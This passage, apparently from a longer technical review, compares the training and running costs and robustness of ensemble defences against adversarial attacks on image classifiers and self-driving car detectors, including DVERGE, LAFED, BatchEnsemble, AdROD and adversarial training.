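
1. It groups the units in all the members by how strongly they respond.
2. It finds the most common strengths and gives each member one of them as its priority.
3. It keeps a unit with a probability of up to about 0.98 if its strength is close to the member's priority. For units far from the priority, the probability falls to about 0.13.

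The members thus learn to rely on different features, and the method adds only counting and sorting to ordinary training. One reported benefit is hard to believe, though. The team measured how well the input gradients of three members line up by adding the cosines for the three pairs. At the 75th percentile of test images, the sum was about ten million times smaller than for ADP. Three cosines add up to 3 at most, so the new method's sum would be below 0.000001. Even random directions in 3,072 dimensions have cosines of around 0.02, so a sum this small looks more like a numerical artefact than diversity. It could arise, for instance, if the members' predictions were so confident that their gradients practically vanished, which would also hinder gradient-based attacks without making the ensemble robust.

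Another way to save time is to generate the training images with faster but weaker attacks. *FASTEN* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this and also encourages diversity in the members' hidden layers, according to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues. A similar change to DVERGE, using one distillation step instead of ten, would cut the passes per batch from 36 to 9 for three members. For twenty members it would cut them only from 580 to 400, because most of those passes come from training every member on every other member's images.

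LAFED builds on DVERGE to improve diversity, and it also reduces that second part somewhat. Each member processes the images distilled from the others separately up to a randomly chosen layer, then mixes them into one. If it mixes them halfway through the network, a member of an eight-network ensemble does the equivalent of four full passes instead of seven. LAFED still needs all of DVERGE's distillations.

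Training for fewer epochs may be the simplest way to save compute. Yang and colleagues found that DVERGE reduces transfer between members very early in training, and suggested that a brief period of fine-tuning could replace the later epochs, but they left this to future work. If 50 epochs were enough, the diversity phase for three ResNet-20s would take about two and a half hours. However, low transfer between members does not guarantee that the ensemble resists outside attacks.

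### Members that share weights

The members considered so far each have their own parameters, but an ensemble can be much smaller if its members share most of them. In *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020), all members use the same weight matrix, and each scales the matrix's rows and columns by its own factors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a separate member needs 65,536 weights, while a BatchEnsemble member adds only 512 numbers. Yang and colleagues consider combining DVERGE with such methods a promising direction. *Ensemble-in-One* has two versions of every layer, so it takes about as much storage as two networks, however many paths through them an ensemble uses.

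Sharing weights among ensemble members saves memory, but each member still has to process the image. It may also make diversity harder to achieve, because members with most of their weights in common are likely to share weaknesses.

AdROD, the camera defence for self-driving cars, illustrates both the savings and the difficulty. It generates its detectors with a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of other networks. A standard hypernetwork is huge. For the small version of the YOLO detector, it needs 88 times as many parameters as the detector itself. Wu and colleagues instead keep one trained detector and generate only a correction to its weights. The correction to each layer is the product of two thin matrices:

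$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

Here Θ holds the original weights. If Θ has b rows and a columns, then B has b rows and r columns, and A has r rows and a columns. With r = 4, the correction for a 256 × 256 layer takes 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This shrank the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Setting r = 1 made the detectors much less accurate, and r = 64 made training unstable.

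Training took about 10 hours on one Quadro 8000 GPU. The system generates only three detectors at a time during training to save memory, but the finished hypernetwork can generate ten or thirty. Training therefore takes the same time and memory however many detectors are used afterwards, unlike in any of the methods above.

The generated detectors still shared weaknesses. In a test with printed patterns that hide stop signs, the attack succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the undefended detector and 61.3% against ten detectors that differed only in their generated weights, which were small corrections to shared weights. Wu and colleagues had to add a second source of diversity by shuffling the image's pixels in small blocks, in a different order for each detector. With both, the attack succeeded in 19.5% of frames.

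### Running the ensemble

Training happens once, but running the ensemble takes computation for every image. This matters most on small devices that have to respond quickly. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer designed for vehicles and robots, a single small YOLO detector processes 66.9 frames per second, while AdROD with ten generated detectors processes 5.4.

Wu and colleagues express the total cost in units of one run of the ordinary detector. For K generated detectors, it is

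$$1.148\,K+1.63$$

which is 13.1 for K = 10 and 36.1 for K = 30. Of the 1.148 per detector, running the detector accounts for 0.938, generating its weights for 0.169 and shuffling the pixels for 0.041. Producing a new network for every frame is thus fairly cheap, and using it is the main expense. Adding detectors lowered the attack's success rate, but the gains beyond ten were small while the cost kept rising in a straight line.

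A second version of AdROD tracks each object from frame to frame and generates detectors only if an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. It generates them one at a time and stops as soon as it finds the object again. Without an attack, this version needs only 3% more computation than the ordinary detector. Under attack, it needs about 5.1 times as much on average, which corresponds to between three and four generated detectors per frame, and processes 13.9 frames per second.

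This average meets the team's deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame. But a frame that needs all ten detectors would take nearly twice as long, and delays are most dangerous on difficult frames. The approach also cannot help with an object that the ordinary detector never found. Triggering the ensemble after one missing frame instead of three reduced the attack's success rate from 5.8% to 3.3% in outdoor tests, but harmless lapses by the detector then triggered the ensemble almost every time.

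A classifier that takes a majority vote could save computation in a similar way. With three members, the third can change the result only if the first two disagree. If they agree on 90% of images, the ensemble runs 2.1 networks per image on average. This shortcut does not work for an ensemble that averages probabilities, and a system that treats any disagreement as an alarm has to run every member. An attacker could also provoke disagreement to slow the system down.

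Adversarial training of a single network, by contrast, adds no computation when the network is run. Other defences against printed patterns vary widely in how much computation they add. In the AdROD tests, a simple filter that smooths suspicious areas needed 1.1 times as much computation as the ordinary detector, and a method that repeatedly masks parts of the image needed 96.6 times as much.

### Could the same computing buy more robustness?

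The simplest alternative to diversity training is a larger ordinary ensemble. DVERGE takes 10.5 hours to train three members, which is enough time to train about 31 ordinary ResNet-20s. The extra members would probably add little robustness unless something made them differ. When Yang and colleagues went from three ordinary members to eight, accuracy rose from 9.6% to only 9.7% under transferred attacks at ε = 0.01, and from 1.1% to 2.8% under full-access attacks.

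Adversarial training is a more serious alternative to DVERGE because it takes almost the same time on the same three networks. The table compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Test | DVERGE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.3 | 77.2 |
| Transferred attacks, ε = 0.01 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Transferred attacks, ε = 0.02 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Transferred attacks, ε = 0.03 | 51.0 | 73.2 |
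| Full access, ε = 0.01 | 37.4 | 69.1 |
| Full access, ε = 0.03 | 2.2 | 48.2 |

DVERGE and adversarial training take about the same amount of computing. DVERGE does better on clean images and against the weakest transferred attacks, but adversarial training does better against transferred attacks at ε = 0.02 and above, and against every attacker with full access to the model. The transferred attacks were made using ordinary ensembles, so these tests were mild for both methods.

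Developers who use adversarial training must still choose between several small networks and one large one. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that an ensemble makes better use of a fixed budget, provided the attack used in training targets the whole ensemble. According to Alam and colleagues' summary, two networks trained together this way were more robust than either a single adversarially trained network or two networks adversarially trained separately. The comparison between the two pairs is fair in computing terms, because attacking two networks together takes the same number of passes as attacking each one separately.

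Later evidence is mixed. In the MRBoost experiments, five jointly trained ResNet-18s did slightly worse under PGD than one ResNet-152 of similar total size, but five trained with boosting did better than the ResNet-152. How the members are trained therefore seems to matter more than whether the parameters are in one network or five.

Parameter counts are also an unreliable measure of computation. Eight ResNet-20s have about a fifth as many parameters as one ResNet-18 but need about three fifths as much arithmetic per image. The ensemble in Deng and Mu's comparison of the two is therefore more efficient than the single network, but by much less than its parameter count suggests.

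The large WideResNet that narrowly beat the CEAT ensembles under AutoAttack needs tens of times as much arithmetic per image as they do. This is only weak evidence for using small ensembles where computing is scarce, because the two results come from different laboratories and most of CEAT's gain over plain adversarial training came from loss terms that a single network could also use. A fair test would train one network and several smaller ones with the same method, number of passes and arithmetic per image.
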